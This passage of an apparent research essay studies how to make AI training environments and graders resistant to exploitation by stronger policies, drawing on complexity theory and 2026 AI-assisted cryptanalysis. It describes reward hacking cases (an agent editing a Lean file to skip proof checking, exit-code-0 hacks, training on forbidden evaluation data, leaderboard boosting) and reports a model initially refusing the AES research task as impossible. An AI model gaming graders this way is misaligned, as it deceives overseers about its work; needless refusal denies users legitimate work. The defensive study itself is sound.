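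A third group of results concerns how often a random lie helps a voter, without considering particular algorithms. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan, in *Elections Can be Manipulated Often*, studied rules for three candidates that treat all candidates alike. Suppose such a rule differs from every dictatorship in at least a share $\varepsilon$ of elections. For each voter, take the probability that replacing their vote with a random one gets them a better winner. These probabilities add up to at least $C\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is a constant. With three candidates a voter can try all six rankings, so the theorem has no computational consequences by itself.

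Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, covered $q \geq 4$ candidates and $n$ voters. They proved that at least a share

$$10^{-4}\,\varepsilon^2\, n^{-3}\, q^{-30}$$

of elections are manipulable, and that randomly reordering four neighbouring candidates in one voter's ranking succeeds with non-negligible probability. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, then removed the requirement that the rule treat candidates alike, at the cost of an even smaller bound.

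These theorems refute any claim that manipulation is hard in the asymptotic sense, since the success probability isn't negligible. But the bounds they give are tiny in practice. With 100 voters, four candidates and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula guarantees a share of about $10^{-30}$, roughly the chance of guessing a 100-bit key. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds aren't tight and that they didn't try to optimise them. A designer who wants concrete security should worry much more about the explicit procedures of Conitzer and Sandholm and of Procaccia and Rosenschein, which succeed on most of the elections they were meant for.

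Later experiments that searched directly for hard cases found some when votes were highly correlated and the election was evenly balanced. Adding a single independent voter made manipulation easy again.

It would be easy to prove that finding exploits in arbitrary environments is NP-hard. A grader can contain any logical formula and give full reward to whoever satisfies it, so finding exploits is at least as hard as solving formulas. The theorem would also be easy to misread, because it wouldn't show that the graders people actually write are hard to exploit, and many of them proved easy to exploit in Rajan's audit.

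### How large the gap must be

Suppose building an environment costs $B$ steps and finding an exploit costs $A$. A policy with $K$ times the builder's computing power can afford $KB$ steps, so the environment withstands it only if

$$\frac{A}{B} > K.$$

This stops the policy from completing the attack, but the policy may still succeed by chance. If its probability of success grows in proportion to the steps it takes, as when guessing keys, keeping that probability below $\varepsilon$ requires a ratio of $K/\varepsilon$.

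Merkle's puzzles, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, show that a substantial gap between an attacker's work and the honest parties' work can still be too small. The puzzles let two people agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper hears everything. Alice sends Bob $n$ puzzles, each of which takes about $n$ steps to solve and contains a serial number and a key. Bob solves one at random and announces its serial number, and Alice looks up the matching key. Each of them does about $n$ steps of work. The eavesdropper can't tell which puzzle Bob chose and may have to solve all of them, which takes about $n^2$ steps.

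With $n$ equal to a billion, Alice and Bob each spend about a billion steps and the eavesdropper up to a billion billion, so an eavesdropper with a billion times Alice's computing power can solve every puzzle. Alice can increase $n$, but her work grows in proportion to the advantage she wants to withstand. The quadratic defences of Gluch and colleagues are even worse for a builder, because the defender needs the larger budget.

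The calculation is different when the gap is exponential. If building the environment takes $n$ steps, the smallest $n$ at which it withstands a policy with a trillion times the builder's computing power depends on the best attack as follows:

| Cost of the best attack | Smallest sufficient $n$ |
|---|---|
| $n^2$ | 1 trillion |
| $n^3$ | 1 million |
| $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ | about 2,600 |
| $2^{n/2}$ | 93 |
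| $2^n$ | 46 |

If the best attack on an existing system takes $2^n$ steps, where $n$ is the key length in bits, adding about 40 bits makes the attack take a trillion times as many steps, because $2^{40}$ is about 1.1 trillion. Going from a 128-bit key to a 168-bit key increases the builder's computation by 72% if it grows with the square of the key length. Another 20 bits would keep the policy's chance of a lucky success below one in a million.

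The 40-bit figure assumes that no attack is much faster than trying every key. Ilango and Lombardi call this optimal security, and show how to achieve it for families of one-way functions under strong unproved assumptions. Practical ciphers seem to come close. The best attack they cite on AES-128 takes about $2^{126.1}$ steps, about a quarter of the $2^{128}$ needed for exhaustive search.

A better algorithm can help an attacker far more than a bigger computer. Against a 168-bit key, an algorithm that halved the exponent would cut the attacker's work by a factor of $2^{84}$, as much as multiplying its computing power by about $2 \times 10^{25}$. The builder could recover by doubling the key length. But an algorithm that took $n^2$ steps would break the key in 28,224 steps, and no practical key length would put it out of the attacker's reach again.

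Extra computing power is therefore easy to offset, as long as the gap really is exponential. The main threat is a policy that uses an algorithm its auditors don't know. $K$ doesn't measure that advantage, and new algorithms broke several well-known hardness assumptions in 2026.

### Whether natural exploits can carry a reduction

Most exploits come from a bug in the grader, a test that checks too little, or an ambiguous instruction, and look nothing like planted cliques. To prove that such an exploit is hard to find, a reduction would have to turn a random instance of a hard problem into an environment where finding the exploit solves the instance.

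Ordinary bugs have no such link to a hard problem. If a builder hides a hard puzzle in an environment whose grader also treats a clean exit as a pass, the policy can exit cleanly without solving the puzzle, and its success can't help anyone else solve it. As in the lost-file task, the reduction has to cover every such workaround. For a large grader, that means proving that it has no ordinary bugs, which is most of the work the builder wanted to avoid.

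The theory fits ambiguous instructions even less well. Impagliazzo's worlds concern problems whose solutions are easy to check, since Grouse, the teacher in his story, must be able to show the class an answer. If only a person can decide whether a reading of the instructions goes against the designers' intent, no program can check a claimed exploit, and hardness results about NP don't apply directly.

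Natural exploits also have no equivalent of a key length that the builder can increase to make them harder to find. If a policy tries an exploit once in a million attempts, that rarity provides about 20 bits of security against that policy. The builder can't add another 40 bits, and a different policy might try the same exploit on its first attempt.

A large, messy grader may still be easy to exploit. Barak gives some reason to think complexity helps, remarking that throwing together many simple operations usually produces a function that is hard to invert. But inverting a function requires hitting one particular output, whereas a policy can use any wrong submission that the grader accepts. Programmers also try to keep graders readable, which preserves the kind of structure an attacker can use. Even for cleaner mathematical problems, the survey *Average-Case Complexity* reports that researchers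 have not found the right techniques for applying the theory to natural problems and distributions.

The best reply is that a builder can add hardness deliberately instead of waiting for it to arise naturally. Conitzer and Sandholm mention a voting rule that is always hard to manipulate, because it counts a vote only if part of it encodes the solution to a hard factoring problem. They dismiss the rule as unsatisfactory, since a vote should express a preference. The equivalent is much less absurd in an environment. The file that holds the grader's verdict can accept changes only from a program with a secret key, which demands nothing extra of an honest policy. Election designers also can't choose voters' preferences, whereas a builder chooses the generator and can draw its keys from a distribution that cryptographers believe is hard.

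This reply works only for exploits that have to go through the chosen component. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the greatest chance that an attacker within the budget breaks the component, and $\varepsilon_2$ the greatest chance that it finds an exploit elsewhere. Then

$$\Pr[A \text{ wins}] \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2.$$

Suppose the component has 100 bits of security and the attacker can make $2^{40}$ guesses. Then $\varepsilon_1$ is $2^{-60}$, about one in a billion billion. If the attacker can exploit the rest of the environment 1% of the time, the bound is still 1%, and a longer key won't lower it. A builder should therefore report the two figures separately, along with the hardness assumption behind the first and the search that produced the second.

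## Checking how hardness assumptions have held up against AI

Nobody can prove the assumption behind the first of those figures, so confidence in it depends on how hard people have tried to refute it. In 2026, AI systems joined the attempt and produced faster attacks and algorithms for several well-studied problems.

| Target | Best result before | Best result after | What still stands |
|---|---|---|---|
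| HAWK-256, a small version of a signature scheme | $2^{64}$ steps | $2^{38}$ steps | The best attack still takes exponential time |
| AES-128 with seven of its ten rounds | $2^{99}$ steps | $2^{89.3}$ to $2^{91.4}$ steps | The full cipher |
| McEliece encryption | Generic decoding | $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, partly conjectural | Disputed at the standard key sizes |
| RSA challenge numbers | 829 bits factored | 896 bits factored | 2,048-bit keys |
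| 3SUM | about $n^2$ steps | $n^{1.9992}$ steps | Practical running times |
| All-pairs shortest paths | about $n^3$ steps | $n^{2.9995}$ steps | Practical running times |
| 3-SAT | $2^{cn}$ steps for a constant $c$ | $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps | Practical running times; P versus NP remains open |

### A signature scheme close to becoming a standard

HAWK is a digital signature scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. NIST was considering it as a standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. HAWK reached the third round of NIST's competition on 14 May 2026, according to the timeline in Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). Anthropic published an attack on 28 July, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records the withdrawal.

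The secret key is a matrix $B$ whose columns describe the lattice. The public key, $Q = B^*B$, reveals the lengths of those columns and the angles between them, but not their directions. Anyone who finds another suitable matrix with the same $Q$ can forge signatures. The best known attack was to search for short vectors in a lattice of dimension $2n$, where $n$ is 512 for HAWK-512. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of this lattice could halve the dimension of the problem, but no one had yet found one.

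Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, get one from the number system that HAWK uses. It has a symmetry $\tau$ that reverses the sign of its generator. Comparing the secret matrix with its image under $\tau$ gives

$$V = B^{-1}\tau(B).$$

The attacker doesn't know $B$, but $V$ satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come entirely from the public key. The whole-number solutions form a lattice of dimension $n$, half the original dimension, and $V$ is one of its shortest vectors. Searching this lattice for short vectors reveals $V$. This supplies the missing symmetry, and van Gent and Pulles's method then recovers a working key.

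One search for a shortest vector in dimension $\beta$ takes about $2^{0.292\beta}$ steps. For HAWK-512, the attack reduces $\beta$ from 452 to 257, which reduces the steps per search from $2^{132}$ to $2^{75}$. Straznickas and Weis put the total for all the searches at no more than $2^{108}$ logic gates, compared with the designers' estimate of $2^{150}$. For HAWK-1024, they put it at no more than $2^{182}$, compared with $2^{288}$. Their less rigorous estimates are lower, at $2^{80.8}$ for HAWK-512 and $2^{146.5}$ for HAWK-1024.

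The researchers ran the attack only on HAWK-256, which HAWK's designers had provided as a challenge. The attack recovers a key within a few hours on one 96-core server. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and $100,000 to find, develop and verify it. The person directing the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice. One of the model's agents rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

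The attack was less surprising than this suggests. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK designer Léo Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human researcher reached similar results later the same week. In its May review, NIST had asked for more analysis of the same problem that turned out to be easier than assumed, though it noted that existing techniques didn't seem to apply. A builder choosing an assumption can look for earlier attacks that nearly worked. HAWK would still be secure with larger keys, but they would make it too inefficient to compete.

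Announced attacks can fail too. In June another team had proposed a polynomial-time attack on HAWK that relied on four unproved heuristics. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with the help of AI models and found that one heuristic didn't hold. A step the attack needs succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at $n=8$ and in none of 51 at $n=16$. Saarinen concluded from how quickly a related quantity grew that the number of attempts needed would grow faster than any polynomial.

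### Seven rounds of AES

The 128-bit version of AES scrambles a message by repeating the same operation, called a round, ten times. Cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate the security margin, which is the distance, measured in rounds or bits, between the best known attack and one that would do damage.

The best attacks on seven-round AES guess a few bytes of the key at each end, use the guesses to undo the outer rounds, and look up what remains in a huge precomputed table describing the middle. The previous record required guessing nine bytes. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini label the table's entries in a way that doesn't depend on one of those bytes, so the attacker no longer has to guess it and needs 256 times fewer guesses. After accounting for the extra work of computing labels and some further optimisations,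 the attack is 200 to 800 times faster by the usual measure of attack time. When they timed the main components of both attacks, the new one was about 360 times faster, or about 115 times faster if the old attack received the same programming optimisations.

The attack is still impractical because it takes at least $2^{89}$ steps and requires someone to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choosing under the secret key. It does not reduce the security of the full cipher.

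Anthropic's account of the search shows how an auditor could stop too early and record a failed search. Claude at first refused to work on the problem, saying that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. After a few messages urging it to look for new ideas, it worked for three days and found the attack's central idea. It refined the attack over the next few days, having produced a billion tokens of output.

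Finding the AES attack took a week. Two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. Nobody can run the full attack, so they tested it on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key, where it recovered all eight keys they tried. They also ran it on real seven-round AES, using the known key to skip the two infeasible stages, and it succeeded in all 50 trials. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because it produces a key that can be tested directly.

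Claude made a much larger advance on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds took $2^{86}$ steps. Claude's attack takes less than an hour on a desktop computer, although the researchers are still working out its exact requirements. Users of the full cipher are unaffected because the other 11 rounds still protect them.

### Why public-key schemes are more exposed

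A public-key scheme needs a public key that lets anyone encrypt messages or check signatures, and a secret shortcut that only the owner has. Few mathematical problems allow this, and those that do have a lot of structure that attackers can exploit. The HAWK attack, for example, depends on the form of the public key and on the secret matrix having determinant 1.

A symmetric cipher, in which both parties share one key, doesn't need a public shortcut. Its designer only has to mix the bits thoroughly, and can add rounds or lengthen the key if attacks improve. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who calls symmetric cryptography "so much nonlinear muddle" and can't imagine a mathematical theory that breaks all of it.

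AES isn't entirely without structure. Nasr and Carlini's attack exploits the algebraic formula behind its substitution table, which the designers chose partly because it provably resists another kind of attack. But designers of symmetric ciphers can add security margin with few drawbacks, whereas HAWK's designers couldn't double their keys without losing the scheme's main advantage. Someone building a training environment doesn't need public-key encryption, so they can usually use symmetric cryptography instead.

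McEliece, a public-key scheme nearly 50 years old, shows that a scheme's age doesn't guarantee its security. Its public key is a matrix that describes an error-correcting code, disguised to look random. A sender encodes a message and adds errors that only the owner of the secret key can easily remove. *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, August 2026) gives an algorithm that distinguishes such codes from random ones in $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, only slightly slower than polynomial time. The paper also describes an extension that decrypts messages, but this extension relies on unproved heuristics.

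*A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (2026) stresses that recognising a disguised code is not the same as decrypting a message. Saarinen adds that the security proofs for Classic McEliece, the standardised version, don't assume that its codes look random. Ghoshal and colleagues couldn't test decryption from start to finish on the kind of code that McEliece uses, and by mid-August Saarinen had found neither convincing evidence for the attack nor a refutation. But AI Frontiers reports preliminary estimates that put the computation needed to find a key below NIST's security thresholds, and says that Ghoshal and colleagues acknowledged AI help with their proof. *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes* (Vedenev, 2026) has since proposed a way to recover the full key from essentially one run of the algorithm.

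Such claims have warranted caution before. In June, the Classic McEliece Team's *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack* (2026) responded to speculation about an attack that would take $2^{610}$ operations, far too many to be a threat. The team cited a 2002 paper that called its own methods an important threat to AES, which has survived. Still, a builder who needs a definite security level in bits today shouldn't base it on McEliece.

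RSA is a public-key system that relies on factoring being hard. People using AI agents have twice broken the public factoring record, which had been 829 bits since 2020, without any new mathematics. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's coding agent, Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

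Factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, according to the usual estimate for the number field sieve, the fastest known method for such numbers. A 1,024-bit number would take roughly 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number tens of billions of times as much. Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors. Better software doesn't change these ratios, but it reduces the computation each step takes, so a budget of $t$ steps should allow for an attacker with better software than the builder's.

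### False hypotheses and unchanged running times

Complexity theorists often assume that a familiar algorithm is nearly the best possible. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero, and simple algorithms take about $n^2$ steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of $n$ points, and standard algorithms take about $n^3$ steps. The hypotheses about these two problems were that no algorithm could lower either exponent by any fixed amount.

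In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which they then simplified and strengthened. The new exponents, 1.9992 and 2.9995, are low enough to refute the hypotheses but make almost no difference in practice. Ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM algorithm saves less than 2% of the running time on a list of a billion numbers. Halving the running time would require a list of $2^{1250}$ numbers.

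The most striking example is the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the formula problem that Bartholdi and colleagues used in their election proof. The hypothesis said that every algorithm for it takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps on some formulas with $n$ variables, for some constant $c>0$. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation with a computer-checked proof. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new algorithm takes about

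$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, so the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of $n$. An internal Claude model had independently found a refutation ten days earlier. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), it used 14 million tokens of output and no human input to find the core algorithm.

The speedup becomes large only on enormous inputs. Even if the constant hidden in the $O$ were 1, the exponent would be about $0.97n$ for a million variables, and it would fall to $n/2$ only at $2^{256}$ variables. The actual algorithm needs still larger inputs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from its parameters that the version achieving the stated bound tries every possible assignment on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The version in the main text does the same on anything below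 $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. For comparison, the observable universe has about $2^{266}$ atoms.

The hypothesis's claim of asymptotic hardness is false, but the concrete claim that this algorithm can't solve a hard formula with 1,000 variables any faster than exhaustive search is still true. HAWK's asymptotic claim still holds, since the new attack takes exponential time, but the concrete claim of 150 bits for HAWK-512 was too high by at least 42 bits. A builder has one environment of fixed size, so the HAWK result should concern them more than the refutation of the hypothesis.

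The refutation does matter for the many proofs that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, including one that finding a clique of $k$ points must take time that grows like $n$ to a power proportional to $k$. Lance Fortnow, who wrote the *Computational Complexity* post, points out that these conclusions have lost their support but may still be true. A builder who hides an override behind a planted clique is little affected, since the hypothesis concerned the hardest instances, not randomly generated ones. Fortnow also notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as Subset Sum or the Traveling Salesman Problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

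P versus NP is still open, and complexity theorists disagree about how soon it will be resolved. In a blog post of 25 November 2026, after a run of AI results in the field, Scott Aaronson wrote that a proof that P ≠ NP felt close for the first time. Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), also believes that P ≠ NP, but he sees no good approach and doesn't expect to live to see a proof by a human or a machine. The disagreement matters little to someone building a training environment, because a proof could still leave us in Heuristica, where typical instances of NP problems are easy.

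### Setting key sizes by the best known attack

Without proofs of hardness, cryptographers set key sizes by convention. They take the best publicly known attack, calculate how much computation it needs at each key size, and choose a size that requires more than any realistic attacker could perform, usually with some margin. HAWK's designers chose their parameters this way.

The figure depends on which attack is used to calculate it. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in the United Arab Emirates, set a series of McEliece challenges and numbered them by how many steps a crude exhaustive search would take, so number 83 would take $2^{83}$ steps. That was the hardest challenge solved by the deadline in 2024. Saarinen has since used an attack that came out of experiments with AI to solve number 252 in about six minutes on a laptop and number 129 in four and a half hours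 on a server. Number 129 took longer, despite being labelled as easier, because the attack works only on certain parameters. The labels were correct for exhaustive search but gave almost no indication of how much work the best attack would take.

A policy stronger than its auditors may know a better attack than the public does. Some people have already been in that position. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and published it on 28 July. Between those dates, anyone relying on the literature would have thought HAWK-512 had 150 bits of security, while a small group knew it had at most 108. According to AI Frontiers, intelligence agencies have tended to keep such discoveries to themselves.

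Adding 40 bits of security offsets a trillionfold advantage in computing power, but it would not have made up for the attack on HAWK-512, which removed 42 bits by the proven estimate and 69 by the heuristic one. HAWK-1024 lost 106 bits by the proven estimate and about 141 by the heuristic one. The larger key lost more because the attack reduces the exponent by a proportion rather than a fixed amount, so a margin against such attacks has to be proportional too.

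A limit on the policy's computation doesn't rule out such a discovery either. A training run of a million attempts at 10,000 tokens each produces ten billion tokens, ten times as many as the AES attack took and about 700 times as many as Claude used to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Training spreads those tokens over many tasks, whereas the research runs concentrated on one problem and built on earlier results. But the comparison suggests that ideas are scarcer than computing power, and bits of security don't measure how hard an idea is to find.

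Builders of training environments have one advantage over the people who maintain encryption standards. NIST estimates that a new algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to come into general use, and an eavesdropper can store today's messages to decrypt later. A builder can replace a weak component before the next run, and the component has to resist attack only while training lasts. A hardness claim for an environment should therefore include a date, the attack used to estimate its bits of security, and the unit used to measure the attack's computation. The unit can change the estimate greatly, as with HAWK-256, where one search at the designers' settings takes $2^{62}$ steps by one standard measure and $2^{74}$ by another.

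Keeping that number up to date will get harder. A policy can only use attacks that it can run during training, so an auditor who spots one can test it, as the HAWK team could. But margins also depend on attacks that need too much computation to run, like the one on AES. Nasr and Carlini report that the model found the core idea in tens of hours, while they spent hundreds on validation. They think an automatic way to check such attacks could have made their work ten times faster. Until one exists, an auditor may have a correct attack for weeks before knowing whether to lower the estimate.

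## Keeping part of the environment secret

Even without a hard problem, a builder can sometimes keep a stronger policy from gaming the environment by knowing something the policy doesn't, as with the debugging password. In a training environment, that secret might be a key that authenticates rewards, a set of hidden tests, or inputs that nobody has sampled yet.

### Signed reward records

In the simplest scheme, the grader signs each verdict with a secret key, and the training program ignores any verdict without a valid signature. A policy that overwrites the verdict file then earns nothing unless it can forge a signature. Like any use of signatures, the scheme assumes that one-way functions exist.

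The signature has to cover more than the reward, or a policy could copy a signed "pass" from an earlier attempt. *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for reward models that run as an outside service, ties each score to the request, the model and the numerical settings that produced it. An auditor can then detect a provider that substitutes a cheaper model or attaches an old result to a new request. *Training Witnesses* (2026) records a whole training run as a signed chain of hashes. Each entry depends on the one before it, so nobody can remove or alter one undetected.

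These methods protect a verdict only after the grader has reached it, and *VRMaaS* does not claim that the reward model is well trained or aligned. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agent edited the proof's source file to turn on a debugging option that skips the final check, then submitted an invalid proof. The grader gave it full reward, and would have signed that verdict if it had held a signing key.

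### Committed hidden tests

A builder can also commit to the tests while keeping them secret. Before the run, the builder publishes a hash computed from the tests and a random string, called a salt. Afterwards the builder reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the tests have not changed. *SettleFL* (2026), a payment protocol for people who train a model jointly, uses signed, salted hashes in this way to fix each round's rewards.

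The commitment mainly protects auditors from the builder, who can't swap in different tests after seeing the results. It needs a hash function for which nobody can find collisions and whose output doesn't reveal the tests. A strong policy can often guess likely tests from a bug report. Without the salt, a policy that could read the published hash could check those guesses without submitting anything, as it could with the scrambled password.

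A commitment doesn't stop the tests from leaking by another route. In *CoHARL* (2026), a model proposes changes to the harness, the code that manages an agent's context and tools, while the agent is in training. Such a change could copy the hidden tests into the agent's context. In one search, the project's safeguard rejected all six proposed changes because they tried to restore access to the tests. In the main run, the researchers found no such access in the code of the five accepted harnesses. Their inspection couldn't rule out other channels, and one did remain, because the agent's rewards still depended on the task's tests.

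### Inputs drawn after the policy has answered

The builder can freeze the policy's submitted program before drawing random inputs and checking the program's outputs. The inputs can't leak beforehand because they don't exist yet.

Suppose the program contains hard-coded answers that are right on 99% of inputs. It passes 100 random tests with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, and 1,000 tests with probability $0.99^{1000}$, about 4 in 100,000. These probabilities don't depend on the policy's capability, because the program is fixed before the tests are drawn. They also require no hardness assumption, such as P ≠ NP.

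| Share of inputs the program gets wrong | Passes 10 tests | Passes 100 tests | Passes 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically never |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a program fails on a share $\delta$ of inputs, a builder needs about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\delta$ tests to keep its probability of passing to at most $\varepsilon$. Training involves many attempts, so $\varepsilon$ has to be small. If a policy submits a million programs that are each correct on 99% of inputs, about 43 of them will pass 1,000 fresh tests, and training will reinforce those. With 2,000 fresh tests per attempt, the expected number falls to 0.002.

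Small hidden sets give much less protection. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, holds back 30% of each task's tests, up to ten. Agents often combined a real algorithm with a hack and so passed many of the hidden tests. Language models that judged the code were much better at detecting hacks than the hidden tests.

More tests don't help if the policy can avoid them. The list function that ended the program with exit code 0 would pass tests on a thousand fresh inputs as easily as on one. A policy that can predict the random number generator can work out the inputs in advance. The builder also needs a way to know the right outputs, such as a trusted reference program or a proof that the policy supplies. The guarantee covers only typical inputs, since a program that misbehaves on one input in a million passes 1,000 random tests 99.9% of the time.

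### What the tests count as correct

All these figures measure agreement with the tests. If the reference program has a bug, testing on 1,000 fresh inputs will reliably reject programs that don't reproduce it.

A hidden test can also be secure and accurate and still reward the wrong behaviour. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gave coding agents a machine-learning task with separate files for training and evaluation. Some agents broke the rules by training on the labelled evaluation file. In one experiment, their models scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293 on a hidden holdout, a set of data kept back for scoring, while the best model trained within the rules scored 0.7695. None of the agents had seen the holdout. The evaluation file contained extra data from the same year as the holdout, so training on it made the models better at what the holdout measured. If the intended task includes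 rules about how to do the work, the builder has to check separately that agents followed them.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking, since a genuine attempt with a bug can do the same.

### How scores reveal a hidden test set

Fresh inputs aren't always available. A bug report may come with only a handful of tests, and labelled medical cases are expensive. Builders then reuse the same hidden set, and every score reveals some information about that set.

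Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how quickly this adds up in machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Suppose the leaderboard depends on $n$ hidden yes-or-no labels. Their "boosting" attack has four steps:

1. Submit $k$ lists of random guesses.
2. Look at the score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that got at least half of the labels right.
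4. For each label, submit the majority vote of the lists that remain.

With 4,000 labels, a typical random list differs from 50% accuracy by less than one percentage point. Each list that survives step 3 is therefore only slightly better than chance on any given label, but the majority vote combines these small advantages. Its accuracy on the hidden labels is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

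where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A thousand submissions give 61% accuracy and 4,000 give 71%, although the attacker has never looked at the data. In Blum and Hardt's experiment, the competition had another 8,000 labels that didn't affect the leaderboard. On those, the final submission was no better than a coin flip.

If scores are exact, an attacker can do better by changing one guess at a time and watching the score, which reveals all 4,000 labels in about 4,000 submissions. Rounding blocks that method, but the boosting attack still works when scores are off by up to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1.6 percentage points here. Kaggle, the competition site that Blum and Hardt studied, rounded scores to five decimal places.

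Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Its error grows at most like $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. The guarantee weakens if one contestant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This matters for builders who run many agents in parallel and give each its own Ladder.

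The Ladder is better suited to helping developers choose between versions of a model than to providing rewards, because a training algorithm has to compare ordinary attempts, and most of those don't set a record.

### The limit on adaptive questions

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues studied the same leak in ordinary data analysis in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to be more than 50% accurate on new data. From the attributes that predicted the label in both sets, an analyst picked the 500 that did so best in the training data. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, which could no longer measure its accuracy because it had been used once to choose the attributes.

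Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares each result on the training data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It can answer a number of questions exponential in the holdout size $n$, as long as the analyst overfits at most about $n^2$ times. A builder could treat visible tests as the training data and hidden tests as the holdout, but a policy that keeps hard-coding the visible tests would use up the budget.

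Without such a budget, the number of questions a mechanism can answer accurately is limited. Suppose a mechanism holds $n$ random samples and must estimate averages over the whole population they came from, such as the share of all possible inputs that a program handles correctly. If the questions are fixed in advance, the sample averages stay accurate for a number of questions exponential in $n$. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that if one-way functions exist, no efficient mechanism can accurately answer more than about $n^3$ adaptive questions, where each question can depend on earlier answers. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about $n^2$. It essentially can't be lowered further, because an efficient mechanism can accurately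 answer roughly $n^2$ adaptive questions by adding noise to each answer.

The attacker in these proofs knows the population but not which samples the mechanism holds. It identifies them with fingerprinting codes, which were invented to mark copies of a film so that the distributor could trace a pirated copy to its buyer. The attacker treats the mechanism's answers like the pirated copy and traces them to the samples used to produce them. It then asks a question for which those samples are unrepresentative of the population.

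The mechanism could defeat the attack by evaluating each question on data outside its sample. To prevent this, the attacker puts a different secret key in each data point and encrypts the question so that the mechanism can read its value only on the points it holds. The hardness assumption therefore helps the attacker. An algorithm that inverted every one-way function would break this encryption, but it would also break the builder's signatures. It wouldn't protect the builder in general, either, because Steinke and Ullman show, without any hardness assumption, that if each data point has on the order of $n^2$ bits, even a mechanism with unlimited computing power fails after about $n^2$ questions.

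### A million attempts on a thousand tests

Suppose a training run makes a million graded attempts at one environment with 1,000 hidden tests, and the reward is the share of tests passed. Exact scores are vulnerable after about a thousand attempts, when the boosting attack would reach 71% on yes-or-no tests. Adding noise to the scores can protect them for longer, but with $n = 1{,}000$ tests, every efficient mechanism fails against the worst attacker at roughly $n^2$, or a million, attempts. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the theorem leaves out constant factors.

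The noise becomes a problem well before that. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2023) describes a mechanism whose noise has a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{k}/n$ for $k$ questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For this run that is 1, as large as the full reward range. With 10,000 hidden tests it would be 0.1, which is tolerable only if the differences between attempts are large.

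Spreading the attempts over many tasks doesn't necessarily help. A million attempts spread evenly over 10,000 tasks is 100 per task, but if each task has only ten hidden tests, $n^2$ is also 100.

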